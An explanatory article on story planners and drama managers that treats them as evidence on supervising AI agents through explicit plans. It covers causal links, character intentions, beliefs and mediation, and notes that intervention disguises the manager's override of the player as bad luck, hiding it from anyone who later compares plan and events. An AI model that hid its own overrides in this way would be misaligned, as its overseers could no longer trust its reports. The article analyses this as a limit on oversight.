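# Drama managers and plan-based story generation as evidence on overseeable AI planning

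## What did drama managers and story planners do?

A story planner is a program that builds a story by searching for a sequence of events that reaches goals an author has set. A drama manager watches an interactive story, in which a person plays one of the characters, and steps in to keep the story's structure satisfying. Researchers have built story planners since the 1970s and drama managers since the 1990s, for entertainment, teaching and training. Because a training exercise need not be dramatic, later work often uses the broader name "experience manager", as Riedl and Bulitko explain in *Interactive Narrative* (2013).

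Many of these programs stored their goals in a form that a person could open and edit, such as a list of coming events or a formula for scoring stories. They therefore provide decades of practical evidence on whether someone can supervise a program by reading and changing its plan, a question people now ask about AI systems.

### States, actions and plans

Story planners borrowed their methods from automated planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions in advance. A *world state* is the set of facts that hold at one moment. An *action* has *preconditions*, facts that must hold before it can happen, and *effects*, the changes it makes to the facts. A *goal* is a set of facts that someone wants to make true, and a *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to one where the goal holds. The story's author describes the facts and possible actions in a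 *domain model*, which defines what can happen in the story world.

Cardona-Rivera, Jhala and colleagues, in *The Story So Far on Narrative Planning*, a survey from 2024, give the formal version, which goes back to a 1971 planning system called STRIPS. Each action a comes with three sets of facts: PRE(a), its preconditions; ADD(a), the facts it makes true; and DEL(a), the facts it makes false. The action can happen in state s if s contains everything in PRE(a). The state that follows is

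s′ = (s \ DEL(a)) ∪ ADD(a),

that is, the old facts without the deleted ones, together with the added ones. A plan succeeds if each action can happen when its turn comes and the last state contains every fact in the goal.

*Game AI as Storytelling*, by Riedl, Thue and Bulitko, uses Little Red Riding Hood as its worked example. At the start, Red has a cake and the wolf has eaten nobody. The goal is that Granny has cake and that neither she nor Red has the status "eaten". Red can achieve this by simply giving Granny the cake. The preconditions of that action already hold and its effect completes the goal, so a planner can stop there with a valid plan that doesn't make a story worth telling.

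Riedl and his co-authors repair this with author goals, which are states that the story must pass through before it ends. They add two, that Red is eaten and that Granny is eaten. The planner then has to produce a longer story, in which Red greets the wolf and tells him about Granny, the wolf eats Red and Granny, the hunter kills the wolf, the two victims escape, and Red finally hands over the cake. This works because the action "eat" in the domain model puts the victim inside the wolf and makes the wolf full, but doesn't kill the victim. If the action were more realistic, the victims would be dead before the hunter could save them. The author therefore shapes the plan through the domain model as well as through the goals.

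A plan can reach the right ending and still lack something a reader would want, such as a character's reason for acting. Cardona-Rivera and colleagues imagine an author who asks only that Han Solo, of *Star Wars*, end up unconscious. A planner might produce a plan in which Princess Leia picks up a blaster and then stuns him. The first step makes the second possible, but nothing in the plan gives Leia a reason to stun him. Richer story plans record how one event enables another (a causal link) and what each character intends.

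### The author, the manager and the player

An interactive story involves an author, a drama manager and a player. The author specifies the story world and what the manager should aim for. Riedl and Bulitko describe the author as someone who wants to tell a story but cannot be present when the player plays it, and so leaves the manager as a surrogate. Bates (1993), in *Artificial Intelligence and Interactive Art*, had similarly called the system the "artist's emissary". The player acts inside the world, usually as the protagonist, and ideally never notices that a manager exists.

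Roberts and Isbell, in *A Survey and Qualitative Analysis of Recent Advances in Drama Management*, find four components in every manager they review. Each manager has a set of plot points (the events important enough to track), a set of actions it can take in the world, a model of how players respond to those actions, and a model of what the story's author wants. Suppose the author wants the player to enter a certain building. The manager could block every other street, which would work but would make the player feel herded. It could instead play noises inside the building to make the player curious, which leaves the player free to walk past.

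That choice is a small example of the field's defining problem. Riedl and Bulitko ask what would happen if a player took the part of Hamlet and killed Claudius in the first act instead of hesitating for three, which the play doesn't provide for. The author wants a well-formed story and the player wants actions to count, and each can get more of what they want only if the other gets somewhat less. Mateas (1999) wrote in *An Oz-Centric Review of Interactive Drama and Believable Agents* that "Story is predestination; interaction is freedom." Researchers came to call this tension the *narrative paradox*.

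One remedy is to write every version of the story beforehand, as in choose-your-own-adventure books, but Riedl and colleagues observe that the amount of writing at least doubles at each branching point. Ten successive choices between two options require 1,024 endings if no branches rejoin, and a player sees only one of them. Another remedy is to limit what the player can do and give a reason for the limits in the story. *A Critical Review of Interactive Drama Systems*, by Arinbjarnar, Barber and Kudenko, covers one system that does this, the Interactive Drama Architecture. Its player discovers their own corpse at the start and continues as a ghost, which explains why they can touch so little. Most research went instead into programs that could decide during play what should happen next.

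### From TALE-SPIN to language models

TALE-SPIN, which James Meehan wrote at Yale in the mid-1970s, generated stories about woodland animals with problems to solve. In one story, Joe Bear is hungry and asks Irving Bird where to find honey. The program stops to let the reader decide whether the bird agrees. If the bird refuses, Joe tries other methods of persuasion from the program's list, first offering a worm and eventually making a threat. Each method has its own preconditions, and the story mostly describes characters working through them. Because the goals belong to the animals, an author who wanted a particular tale had to arrange the world so that the animals' efforts would produce it. TALE-SPIN had a separate mode for this, according to Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 5.2*.

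Michael Lebowitz thought that simulating characters' lives would seldom produce interesting enough stories, so his program UNIVERSE, built at Columbia University, planned soap opera plot outlines around the author's goals rather than the characters'. The central example in Lebowitz (1985), *Story Telling as Planning and Learning*, is a goal called "churn", which means keeping two lovers apart. A serial can hardly do without this goal, though the lovers would not choose it. UNIVERSE looked up the goal in a library of "plot fragments", which were ready-made schemes with roles to fill and further goals to pursue, and selected one called "forced marriage". As it worked, it printed the current goal, the available fragments and the one it selected. In the resulting plot, Stephano threatens his daughter-in-law Liz, Liz tells her lover Neil that she doesn't love him, and Daphne seduces Neil. A person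 could follow every step from "churn" to the choice of Daphne, but the trace could not explain why she was chosen over the other eligible characters, because the program had picked her at random.

Both programs told stories to a reader. The idea of a program that would manage a story around a participant is usually credited to Brenda Laurel's 1986 dissertation, though Riedl and Bulitko credit Joseph Bates in 1992. Laurel described an expert system called the Playwright that would control both the characters and the world. Crawford's *Fate Makes the Storyworld Go 'Round* lists the thirteen functions she gave it, including modelling the plot so far, simulating what characters might do next, evaluating the results, directing the characters and learning from the past. Laurel's system was only a proposal, and Bates's Oz Project at Carnegie Mellon University was the first to try to work out what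 such a system would need.

The best-known Oz experiment used no computer. Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 8.4*, describes how the group staged a bus station with a few boxes and chairs, and trained actors to play an unhelpful clerk, a nearly blind passenger and a young thug. A hidden director followed a graph of possible events and spoke to the actors through wireless headphones. The participant, who had come to buy a bus ticket to get to a funeral, met delays, a plea for help and then a robbery at knifepoint, during which the clerk offered them a gun. Participants found it gripping, but observers found it slow and some lost track. The researchers concluded that good pacing for someone inside a story differs from good pacing for an audience. The experiment is useful evidence about what players enjoy, but it provides very little evidence about whether software could do the director's job. It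 also included an early lapse in control when one participant fired the gun into the air and the actor playing the thug dropped to the floor without waiting for his cue.

The Oz group then built a software manager that searched through and scored possible continuations of a story. In the 2000s, other researchers replaced the search with policies that a program learned before play began. In the same decade, systems such as Mimesis and the Automated Story Director put a story planner inside the manager, while Façade, a short playable drama about a failing marriage, combined several approaches. By the 2020s, developers were also running stories with language models, programs that generate text from patterns learned from large amounts of writing. A language model can improvise with a player in ordinary prose without a domain model or an explicit plan, though a developer may add either. Cardona-Rivera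 and colleagues, planning researchers with a stake in the matter, argue that systems without plan-like structure lack a precise account of how to shape a story so that an audience reaches the intended understanding.

### Three designs

Underneath this history lie three ways of getting a story out of a program, and they put the author's wishes in different places.

A drama manager can plan the story's events. The Automated Story Director starts with the author's preferred story, written as a plan that includes the player's expected actions, and searches for a new plan if the player makes the current one impossible. At any moment, the plan specifies what the manager is trying to make happen next.

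A manager can also score possible experiences and choose its interventions accordingly, as the Oz manager did. In Mateas's account, the author writes an ordinary linear story as a sequence of important moments, perhaps twelve to fifteen for a feature film, then tries to work out why that order is good. The author turns the answers into an *evaluation function*, a formula that scores any ordering, and checks that it ranks the original story high. Twelve moments have some 479 million possible orderings, most of them nonsense. Each time the player brings about a plot point, the manager considers its own possible moves and the player's possible replies through to the end of the story, then makes the move most likely to lead to a high score. The author can read the formula, but no document sets out the story that the manager will steer towards, and that story may change with the player's next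 action. A high score does not mean that the player is satisfied, because the function measures how good the story is in the author's eyes, as Roberts and Isbell stress. They leave open whether the author's satisfaction or the player's should come first.

A story may also have no overall plan. In an *emergent narrative*, the author creates characters with their own goals and lets events arise from what they and the player do. Aylett's *Emergent Narrative, Social Immersion and "Storification"* proposes this as a way around the clash between a scripted story and a free participant, since the player has no script to break. But it can be hard for the author to predict what will happen. Mateas describes this difficulty in a related case, where characters are built from simple low-level mechanisms in the hope that a personality will emerge. Authors can only make informed guesses about the mechanism,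 then run the system to see how the characters behave. A story that emerges from its characters seems open to the same difficulty, even if each character has a legible plan, as Joe Bear does.

Riedl and Bulitko place most systems somewhere between the extremes of "strong story", where characters do nothing without the drama manager's permission, and "strong autonomy", where characters know nothing about the plot.

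### Four tests for a plan

Drama managers are relevant to AI oversight because they worked in conditions similar to those of today's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a user's behalf. An author with legitimate authority set the aims and then left. The drama manager pursued those aims through structures the author could inspect, while a player whom neither could predict kept changing the world. Many of today's agents also write out a plan before they begin. The most obvious difference is that a story planner acts directly from its plan, whereas an agent's written plan may constrain its actions less. This makes the older systems a favourable case for control through explicit plans, and if such plans failed to give authors control even there, the reasons are worth knowing.

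"Explicit" can refer to several virtues, and a plan can have one without the others. A plan is *readable* if a person can tell from it what the system intends and why. UNIVERSE's printed trace came close, apart from the random choices. A plan is *followed* if the system acts according to it, or visibly revises it when changing course. The thug who fell without his cue departed from the director's plan, however good the effect. A plan is *correctable* if a person can change the system's behaviour in the way they intend by changing the plan, or the goals or model behind it. Lebowitz demonstrated this on a small scale by rerunning the soap opera with one more goal, that Neil should get together with a character named Renee. UNIVERSE cast Renee as the seducer in Daphne's place, and also had to find someone else to attempt Stephano's murder, which had been Renee's part in the first version.

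Last, a plan is *complete* if it contains the considerations that determine whether the outcome is acceptable. Red's one-step plan to deliver the cake is easy to read but incomplete, because it leaves out the wolf the author wanted.

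## What does a story plan record?

Researchers have mostly dealt with incomplete plans by adding characters' reasons, failed schemes and mistaken beliefs to the events the plans record. What a person can learn from a story plan depends on which of these the planner includes in it and what it stores elsewhere.

### The planning problem

An author gives the planner a problem with five parts, which Cardona-Rivera and colleagues write as ⟨L, I, A, G, f⟩. L contains every fact that the author's vocabulary can express, together with its negation. I is the initial state, which lists only the facts that are true, and any fact it omits counts as false. A is the set of actions, G is the goal, and f assigns each action a cost. This cost is usually 1, so the lowest-cost plan is the shortest one, but a plan's length is a poor guide to the quality of the story.

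Each action updates the state by deleting some facts and adding others. If Red walks from the wood to Granny's cottage with the cake, the planner deletes "Red is in the wood", adds "Red is at the cottage" and keeps "Red has the cake", because walking doesn't change that fact. Applying the actions in order produces a sequence of states that anyone with the domain model can check by hand.

Because the world is fictional, the author can also leave parts of the initial state, I, undecided. Cardona-Rivera and colleagues describe an algorithm called Initial State Revision, which sorts facts into true, false and undetermined, then settles the undetermined ones in whatever way helps the story. If the author never specified whether the hunter owns a gun, the planner can give him one. A person reviewing the plan then has to review the initial state too, because the planner has supplied part of it.

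### Steps, links and threats

A chain of states shows what happens, but a reader has to work out which events depend on which. Partial-order plans store those dependencies. *Narrative Planning* (Riedl and Young 2014, first published in 2010) defines such a plan as ⟨S, B, O, L⟩. S is the set of steps. B records which character or object fills each role in a step. O is a set of orderings, each requiring one step to come before another. L, unrelated to the L of the planning problem, is the set of causal links. A link from step s₁ to step s₂, labelled with a fact p, records that s₁ makes p true and that s₂ needs it. If nothing in the plan orders two steps, they can happen in either order.

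The planner builds this structure backwards. It begins with two dummy steps, a start whose effects are the initial state and an end whose preconditions are the goal. Every precondition without a causal link is a flaw. The planner picks a flaw, finds a step that would make the precondition true, and adds a link. If the step is new to the plan, its own preconditions become further flaws. When the planner cannot repair a flaw, it goes back to an earlier choice and tries another option.

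A step can also undo what another step needs. Step t *threatens* a link from s₁ to s₂ if t makes the link's fact false and could fall between the two. The planner can remove the threat by placing t after s₂ (*promotion*), placing it before s₁ (*demotion*), or restricting who takes part in t (*separation*). For instance, if the plan has the hunter killing an animal not yet specified, the planner can protect the wolf by ruling him out as the victim. The plan is finished when every precondition is supported and no threats remain.

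### Little Red Riding Hood by hand

*Dynamic Experience Management in Virtual Worlds for Entertainment, Education, and Training* (Riedl, Stern and colleagues, 2008) includes the plan their Automated Story Director used for this tale. The plan's events are much the same as those in the version with author goals, but the wolf can eat Red and Granny in either order.

A version in which the wolf eats only Granny is short enough to work through in full. At the start, the wolf is alive, Granny is free, and Red is in the wood with the cake. At the end, Granny must be free and have the cake. The author also requires that Granny be inside the wolf at some point. Riedl and colleagues call this kind of author goal an *island*. They represent it as a step with preconditions but no effects, which the planner must include somewhere in the plan.

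| Step | What it needs, and where that comes from | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The wolf meets Red | The wolf is alive (start); Red is in the wood (start) | The wolf knows where Granny lives | |
| 2. Red walks to the cottage | Red is in the wood (start) | Red is at the cottage | Red is in the wood |
| 3. The wolf eats Granny | The wolf is alive (start); the wolf knows where Granny lives (step 1); Granny is free (start) | Granny is inside the wolf | Granny is free |
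| 4. The hunter kills the wolf | The wolf is alive (start) | The wolf is dead | The wolf is alive |
| 5. Granny escapes | Granny is inside the wolf (step 3); the wolf is dead (step 4) | Granny is free | Granny is inside the wolf |
| 6. Red gives Granny the cake | Red is at the cottage (step 2); Red has the cake (start); Granny is free (step 5) | Granny has the cake | Red has the cake |
| Island | Granny is inside the wolf (step 3) | | |
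| End | Granny is free (step 5); Granny has the cake (step 6) | | |

The second column lists fifteen causal links, which the planner might find in this order. Granny must have the cake at the end, so the planner adds step 6, and then step 2 to get Red to the cottage. The island requires Granny to be inside the wolf, so the planner adds step 3, and then step 1 because the wolf can't find her without it. Granny must also be free at the end. She is free at the start, but the wolf's meal would break any link from the start to the end, and the meal can't be moved after the end. The planner therefore adds an escape, which requires the wolf to be dead.

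Three threats remain. Walking to the cottage takes Red out of the wood, where the wolf has to meet her, so step 2 must follow step 1. Killing the wolf would prevent him from meeting Red or eating Granny, so step 4 must follow step 3. The escape takes Granny out of the wolf, so it must follow the island. All three repairs are promotions, because demotion would fail each time: nothing can precede the start, and Granny can't escape before the wolf eats her.

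The finished plan puts steps 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 in that order and lets Red walk to the cottage at any time between the first and the last. It therefore covers four slightly different sequences of events, all of which work. A reader can also use the plan to find out why a step is there and what depends on it. Someone who wonders why the wolf talks to Red can follow the link from step 1 to step 3 and see that he learns where Granny lives. The plan also shows that cutting the hunter would make Granny's escape fail, and the delivery of the cake with it.

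### Giving characters reasons

The links show how the hunter's shot serves the plot, but the hunter has no reason to fire. Riedl and Young illustrate the problem with a king, a knight and a princess. The author asks for an ending in which the king is dead and the princess is locked in a tower. An ordinary planner can satisfy this by having the princess kill the king and then lock herself in the tower.

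Riedl and Young considered simpler remedies before changing the plan format. The author could forbid princesses from killing kings, but that would also rule out a story in which a princess kills a king in self-defence. The planner could give better scores to plans in which characters seem motivated, but it might still find a shorter, senseless plan first and return it, because that plan would count as a solution. They therefore changed what counts as a solution in their planner, IPOCL (Intent-based Partial Order Causal Link).

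An IPOCL plan records *frames of commitment* in addition to the steps, roles, orderings and links. Each frame specifies a character, a goal, the steps the character takes towards it and a final step that achieves it. An earlier event or the initial state must give the character that goal. Accidents and forces of nature, called happenings, need no frame. Any other step that belongs to no frame is an *orphan*, and a plan with an orphan is incomplete even if every precondition holds and no threats remain.

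The six-step plan is unfinished by this standard. The author could put the wolf's appetite and Red's errand into the initial state, and being eaten could give Granny the goal of getting out, but the hunter still needs a motive. In Riedl and Young's Aladdin domain, a monster can appear threatening to a character, which makes the character intend the monster to die. Step 4 would have its frame if the wolf appeared threatening to the hunter beforehand.

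A frame doesn't necessarily show why the planner included a step. In another of Riedl and Young's examples, the author wants the President of the United States to become corrupt. The planner adds a bribe from a villain, because bribery has that effect, and only then looks for something the villain might want from it. In this domain, a bribe corrupts the President, puts him under the villain's control, gives him the money and leaves the villain without it. From these effects, the planner selects control as the villain's goal, though Riedl and Young remark that it could equally have selected corruption.

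The finished plan therefore contains two explanations for the bribe. The causal link from the bribe to the ending records how the bribe serves the author, while the frame records a motive that the planner added afterwards to make the villain believable. Both are useful, but someone checking what the program is trying to bring about needs the link, because the frame describes a fictional character's mind.

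### Schemes that fail

In IPOCL, every frame ends in success, so every character who forms a goal achieves it, a limitation its designers acknowledged. It can produce the usual tale of Little Red Riding Hood, because the wolf eats Granny before the hunter kills him, but not a version in which the hunter arrives in time to save her. In that version, the wolf's conversation with Red would be part of a scheme he never completes.

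Ware, Young and colleagues (2013), in *A Computational Model of Plan-Based Narrative Conflict at the Fabula Level*, removed this limitation by keeping some of the threats that planners normally eliminate. (The fabula is the sequence of events in the story world, as distinct from how they are told.) Their planner, CPOCL, marks each step as executed or non-executed. A non-executed step is one that a character intended to take but never did. Causal links can lead into such a step, but not from it to an executed step.

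Their example is a Western. A snake bites a boy named Timmy, and his father Hank steals medicine from Carl's shop to heal him. The sheriff kills Hank in a shootout, and Carl takes the medicine back. The plan still contains the step in which Hank heals Timmy, marked as not executed. It also keeps the causal link from the theft to the healing, and Carl's recovery of the medicine threatens that link.

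Ware and colleagues define conflict as this pattern. One character's plan contains a link from s₁ to s₂, a step t in another plan threatens that link, and at least one of s₂ and t never happens. If both plans belong to the same character, the conflict is internal. If t is an accident, the planner assigns it to a special character called Fate. A character may also want something to stay as it is, as Granny presumably wants not to be eaten. The planner represents that wish as a dummy step at the end of the plan, with a link to it that other events can threaten.

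In the version where the hunter arrives in time, "the wolf eats Granny" stays in the plan as a step that never happens, and the hunter's shot threatens the link that keeps the wolf alive for that step. The plan now holds more of the story but is easier to misread, because someone who overlooks the marks will think that Granny gets eaten.

A story plan is incomplete even as a record of conflict. Ware and colleagues describe conflicts along seven dimensions. A reader can take the participants, the reason and the duration directly from the plan. The other four are how evenly matched the sides are, how direct the conflict is, how much is at stake and how it turns out for each character. Assessing these requires further estimates of how likely each scheme was to succeed and how satisfied each character would be with the result.

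### Characters who are mistaken

A character may also act on a false belief. Cardona-Rivera and colleagues discuss the scene in *The Empire Strikes Back* where Han Solo hides his ship inside a giant worm, thinking it is a cave in an asteroid. If all the characters shared the planner's knowledge, flying into the worm would look senseless, so the planner needs somewhere to store what Han believes.

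*A Possible Worlds Model of Belief for State-Space Narrative Planning* (Shirvani, Ware and Farrell, 2017) proposed storing a character's beliefs as another possible state of the world. *Sabre* (Ware and Siler, 2021) presented a planner built on this idea. Each state in Sabre assigns a value to every fact and, for each character, points to the state that the character believes is real. That believed state has its own pointers, which represent what the character thinks other characters believe, and Sabre sets no fixed limit on how many levels of belief can be nested this way.

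*An Answer Set Encoding for Narrative Planning with Theory of Mind* (Siler and Ware, 2025) explains how characters' beliefs change. Each action has an observability condition for each character. In the paper's example, a teenager buys shoes at the mall, and the teenager's mother observes this only if she is there too. If she is elsewhere, the purchase changes the real state but not her belief state. Because a belief is a complete state, a character can be wrong about something but cannot be unsure about it.

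Sabre also replaces goals with utility functions, which assign a number to each state. The author has one function, and each character has their own. A solution is a sequence of actions that leaves the author's utility higher than it was at the start. Every action also needs an *explanation* for each character who chooses to take it. An explanation is a plan in that character's mind that starts from what they believe just before acting, begins with the action, and ends with higher utility for them. If the plan relies on another character's cooperation, that character's actions need explanations too. The rest of the plan need not happen, so characters' plans can fail without the marked steps that CPOCL uses.

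When Little Red Riding Hood arrives to find the wolf in Granny's bed, the planner needs to track what each character believes. In Red's belief state, Granny is in the bed, so walking up to it with the cake is a reasonable way to begin delivering it. The wolf's disguise also requires the planner to track beliefs about other characters' beliefs. He expects Red to come closer because he believes that she believes he is Granny, so the planner must explain her approach both in the real story and in the plan he imagines.

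The character's action must also contribute to the imagined plan. Planners test this by different rules, so what counts as a reason depends partly on the planner. Shirvani and colleagues' 2017 model looks for causal links between the action and the character's gain. Sabre rejects an explanation if the character could do at least as well by leaving out some of its actions. Siler and Ware's 2025 system skips the action, along with any later ones that become impossible without it, and checks whether the character ends up worse off. This test is stricter than the 2017 one, so an action can have a valid explanation in the older model and none in the newer one.

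Sabre models beliefs but returns actions in a strict order, and Siler and Ware describe combining its kind of beliefs with partial-order plans as an open problem. A Sabre plan would give Red's walk to the cottage a fixed place in the sequence, without recording that three other places would work as well. A person could reconstruct the causal links from the domain model, but the planner no longer builds the story from them.

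### Agreement without a common format

By 2024, Cardona-Rivera and colleagues could list many features that story planners shared. Most treat characters, places and actions as basic, and several distinguish the ending an author wants from states the story must pass through first. Several, including IPOCL, also separate deliberate actions from happenings, and researchers now largely assume that characters need intentions. They also broadly agree that what came before must meet each event's preconditions, because audiences otherwise struggle to follow the story.

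Researchers disagree about what else matters. Some model deception, while others model suspense or conflict. Each choice tends to add new kinds of facts to the problem and new rules to the planner. Cardona-Rivera and colleagues think this is unavoidable, because storytelling is a design task with no universal list of important qualities. As a result, the field has no standard format for stating a story-planning problem.

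The type of planner also affects what a reader can learn from a plan about why an event happens. Partial-order planners keep causal links. Hierarchical planners break large tasks into smaller ones, much as UNIVERSE did with its plot fragments, so a reader can trace an event back to the task it belongs to. Most current planners search forward from the initial state and produce a sequence of steps. Someone who has learned to review plans from one system would have to learn again for another.

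Haslum showed in 2012 that an ordinary planner can handle character intentions if a program first translates the problem into standard form. Cardona-Rivera and colleagues describe two such translations. One preserves IPOCL's requirements exactly but can make the problem exponentially larger. The other avoids that growth, and an ordinary planner using it usually, but not always, returns a plan in which every character has a motive.

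### What the plan leaves out

In the Little Red Riding Hood plan, Red delivers the cake after Granny escapes. She could also deliver it before the wolf arrives. The wolf would then eat Granny, the hunter would kill the wolf, and Granny would climb out and still have the cake. This second plan has the same six steps and satisfies the same goal and island. Only one of its fifteen causal links is different, the one that supplies "Granny is free" to step 6. Most people would probably prefer the first story, which ends with a reunion. Neither plan records why a planner chose it over the other.

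Riedl and Young's Aladdin story shows how a working system makes such choices. The author's goal was for King Jafar to be married to Jasmine and for a genie to be dead. Riedl and Young printed part of the log that IPOCL, their planner, kept while it worked. The first entry deals with the marriage and shows 98 ways to continue, along with the number of the one selected. The next entry records that the planner created a wedding in the castle to bring about the marriage. The log therefore gives the purpose of the new step, but not why the planner chose that continuation over the other 97.

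The reasons were in the scoring formula, or *heuristic*, that guided the search. A lower score meant that a partial plan looked closer to a solution. The planner added 1 for each action and each remaining flaw, and 5,000 whenever a character had a goal that was not on the list Riedl and Young had written for that character. Jafar's list had one entry, being married to Jasmine. Aladdin's had several, including killing the dragon and getting the lamp for the king. Riedl and Young say they based the penalties on their intuitions about the characters and the kind of story they wanted. They mention leaving off the goal "Jafar intends that Jasmine is dead."

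The finished plan records that Jafar intends to marry Jasmine. A reader would naturally take this as a fact about Jafar, but it is also the result of a heuristic that heavily penalized every other ambition. Riedl and Young printed the full list of penalties, so readers could find the preference there. An author who disliked Jafar's motive could edit the plan, but that would change only this story. To change what the planner tended to produce, the author would have to edit the heuristic. The author also could not easily work out the planner's reasons by studying the alternatives, because IPOCL visited 673,079 partial plans before finding this one.

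Later planners have put preferences into the search too. Ware, Senanayake and Farrell (2023), in *Causal Necessity as a Narrative Planning Step Cost Function*, noticed that a forward planner treats all the available next actions as equally good. If the player walks to a crossroads, a human storyteller would probably choose a second event that makes use of the first, but the planner is just as likely to try something unrelated. They therefore assigned a lower cost to any action whose removal would make the remaining sequence impossible to carry out. In their worked examples, such an action has a cost of 0.4 instead of 1.

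Ware and colleagues meant the discount to help find solutions faster, but it also favours some stories over others. They show where it departs from a storyteller's judgement with a planning problem based on *Treasure Island*, in which Jim Hawkins spreads a rumour of treasure that gives Long John Silver a reason to sail. The rumour gets no discount because the voyage would still be physically possible without it, even though it would make no sense. They considered testing whether an action was necessary to the story instead, but decided against it because the extra searches would take too long.

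Some qualities that an author wants appear neither in the goals nor in a score. The PROVANT planner produces stories with a Hollywood-style struggle between a hero and an opponent. Cardona-Rivera and colleagues point out that its stated goals don't guarantee this. The planner guarantees it by skipping any part of the search that lacks the required form. A reader of a PROVANT plan might notice the struggle but couldn't tell from the plan whether the author required it or it arose by chance. IPOCL's rule about motives works the same way, since it isn't among the author's goals.

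A plan may also leave out details on purpose. In the Automated Story Director's version of Little Red Riding Hood, Red and the wolf have their well-known exchange before he eats her, but the plan requires only that he eat her. The programs that play the two characters have several versions of the conversation and perform one that suits the circumstances. Riedl and colleagues preferred this arrangement because a plan that covers only the main events seldom needs to change when a player does something unexpected. However, a person who approved every step of the plan would not have seen the wolf's lines.

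## What happened to the plan when the player departed from it?

The plan for Little Red Riding Hood works only if everyone plays their part, and a player in the role of the hunter may shoot the wolf on sight. *Mediation* is a technique for keeping a story plan workable when a player does something like this. It was invented for a system called Mimesis (Robertson and Young, 2014, *Finding Schrödinger's Gun*), and many later drama managers adopted it.

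*Towards an Architecture for Intelligent Control of Narrative in Interactive Virtual Worlds* (2003) describes a design for Mimesis in which a modified version of the shooting game Unreal Tournament ran the virtual world and a separate program, the controller, reasoned about the story and the player's part in it.

### Which actions break a plan

*Proactive Mediation in Plan-Based Narrative Environments* (Harris, 2005), a thesis on Zocalo, the successor to Mimesis, gives the most detailed account of the method. Before the game carried out a player's command, Zocalo translated it into the same form as a plan step and compared it with the plan. An action is *constituent* if the plan already includes it, as when the hunter kills the wolf after the wolf has eaten Granny. It is *exceptional* if it would break a causal link that the rest of the plan still depends on. Every other action is *consistent*,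 and the story continues. Harris says that most player actions are consistent.

A player's action is exceptional if it makes a link's fact false between the two steps that the link joins. The planner uses the same test to detect threats.

Suppose the wolf learns where Granny lives, which is step 1 of the six-step plan, and the hunter then kills him. "The wolf is alive" becomes false. Three links carry that fact from the start of the story to steps 1, 3 and 4. The link to step 1 no longer matters because that step is over. The other two break, so the wolf can't eat Granny in step 3 and the hunter can't kill him in step 4. If Granny never ends up inside the wolf, the author's island fails and she has nothing to escape from in step 5. Step 6 needs Granny to be free, and the plan relied on that escape to free her.

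The early shot is a problem only because of the island. The ending is still possible, since Granny is free and Red could bring her the cake.

Mediation can catch only the departures that the domain model describes. If the hunter shoots Red instead, no link in the six-step plan breaks, because none of the steps lists "Red is alive" as a precondition. The manager would class the shot as consistent and keep waiting for her to deliver the cake. An author who noticed this could add the precondition to Red's steps, and mediation would then protect her. But a person reading the plan can't tell whether the author forgot a precondition or left it out because the story doesn't need it.

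### Making the action fail or changing the story

A manager that detects an exceptional action can respond by *intervention*, replacing the action with a similar one that leaves the plan intact. The author writes these substitutes, called *failure modes*, in advance. In Riedl and Bulitko's example, the hunter's gun jams, so the wolf survives and all fifteen links hold. In Harris's example, Indiana Jones reaches for an idol that would set off a trap, and a colleague grabs his wrist.

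The alternative is *accommodation*, in which the action succeeds and the planner changes the rest of the story. In Robertson and Young's procedure, the planner deletes the broken link, the step that needed it, and every later step that depends on that step, directly or indirectly. It adds the player's action to the plan as something that has happened, then searches for new steps that lead from there to the original goal. After the early shot, the planner would remove steps 3 to 6 and need new steps to reach the island and the ending. The search would fail if it could use only the actions in the six-step plan, because none of them can bring a wolf back to life. The manager would then have to intervene or give up the island.

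Planning can take longer than a player will wait, so Zocalo prepared its responses beforehand. It went through the plan interval by interval, found every exceptional action open to the player, and stored the possible responses in a *policy table*. Because an intervention requires only a look-up, Zocalo began the story with a table containing only interventions and added accommodations as the planner produced them. Overriding the player was the default at the start, and it remained the fallback whenever the planner had not produced an accommodation in time. For some exceptional actions the table had no response, and Harris says the system could then only let the plan fail or tell the player that the action was impossible.

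Intervention keeps the plan that the author approved, so the plan stays readable and events continue to follow it. To do this, the manager overrides the player and disguises the override as bad luck, such as a jammed gun. Anyone who later compared the plan with what happened would find a close match, and could miss that the player had spent the whole session trying to do something else. Accommodation lets the player's choice stand, but the manager then follows a plan the author may never have seen.

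Later designers mostly chose accommodation. *Invisible Dynamic Mechanic Adjustment in Virtual Reality Games* (Robertson, Cardona-Rivera and Young, 2020) reports that modern managers of this type dropped intervention because it can break the player's suspension of disbelief.

### Four repairs

The Automated Story Director was one of the managers that stopped blocking players. When a player's action broke a link, it tried four repairs in order, each of which gave up more of the author's story:

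1. Keep every step and look for a new way to supply the missing fact.
2. Remove the steps that depended on the fact, keep the islands, and plan again.
3. Remove the islands that depended on it too, and plan again.
4. Discard the plan and adopt other goals and islands from a ranked list that the author has written.

If all four failed, the director stopped managing the story and left the characters to carry on by themselves.

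Riedl and colleagues added two characters to their version of Little Red Riding Hood to give the director more options. A fairy can revive the dead, and a monster called Grendel can swallow people alive, as the wolf does. The player is the hunter. If the hunter kills the wolf before it has eaten anyone, the fairy revives it. The revival would add one step to the six-step plan, between the shot and step 3, and that step would supply "the wolf is alive" to steps 3 and 4. The other thirteen links would stay the same.

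If the hunter also kills the fairy, Grendel takes over the eating. This repair is possible because Riedl and colleagues' islands require that Red and Granny be eaten but don't specify by whom. The island in the six-step plan names the wolf, so Grendel couldn't satisfy it. An author can therefore permit or forbid a class of repairs by rewording one line, which makes islands one of the easier parts of the system to correct.

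If the player, as the hunter, kills Grendel as well, the director has to drop the islands, and nobody gets eaten. Riedl and colleagues report anecdotally that most players were content to watch until it was time for the rescue, but others made a game of protecting Red and Granny until the director gave up.

The director identified which facts the plan's remaining steps needed and instructed its own characters not to make any of them false. The characters could otherwise improvise, but interfering with the plan was "a right only bestowed upon the interactive participant."

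Riedl and colleagues used the same director in IN-TALE, a prototype for military training, where the repairs strayed further from the original story. The learner plays a captain who must keep order in a foreign marketplace. In the author's plan, a merchant named Hasan seems friendly but gives small signs that something is wrong. He later plants a bomb, which turns out to be a dud but throws the market into chaos. The chaos is an island, a state the story must pass through, because the learner is there to practise restoring order.

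If the learner detains Hasan before he can plant the bomb, the director has a magistrate release him. If the learner also searches him and finds the bomb, Hasan becomes a criminal and the magistrate can't release him, so his accomplice Ayad uses the arrest to start a riot. If the learner finds the bomb after Hasan has planted it and calls in a squad to disarm it, Hasan gets a second bomb. The story world contains a limited number of bombs, so the director eventually tries something else, such as a sniper attack on the market.

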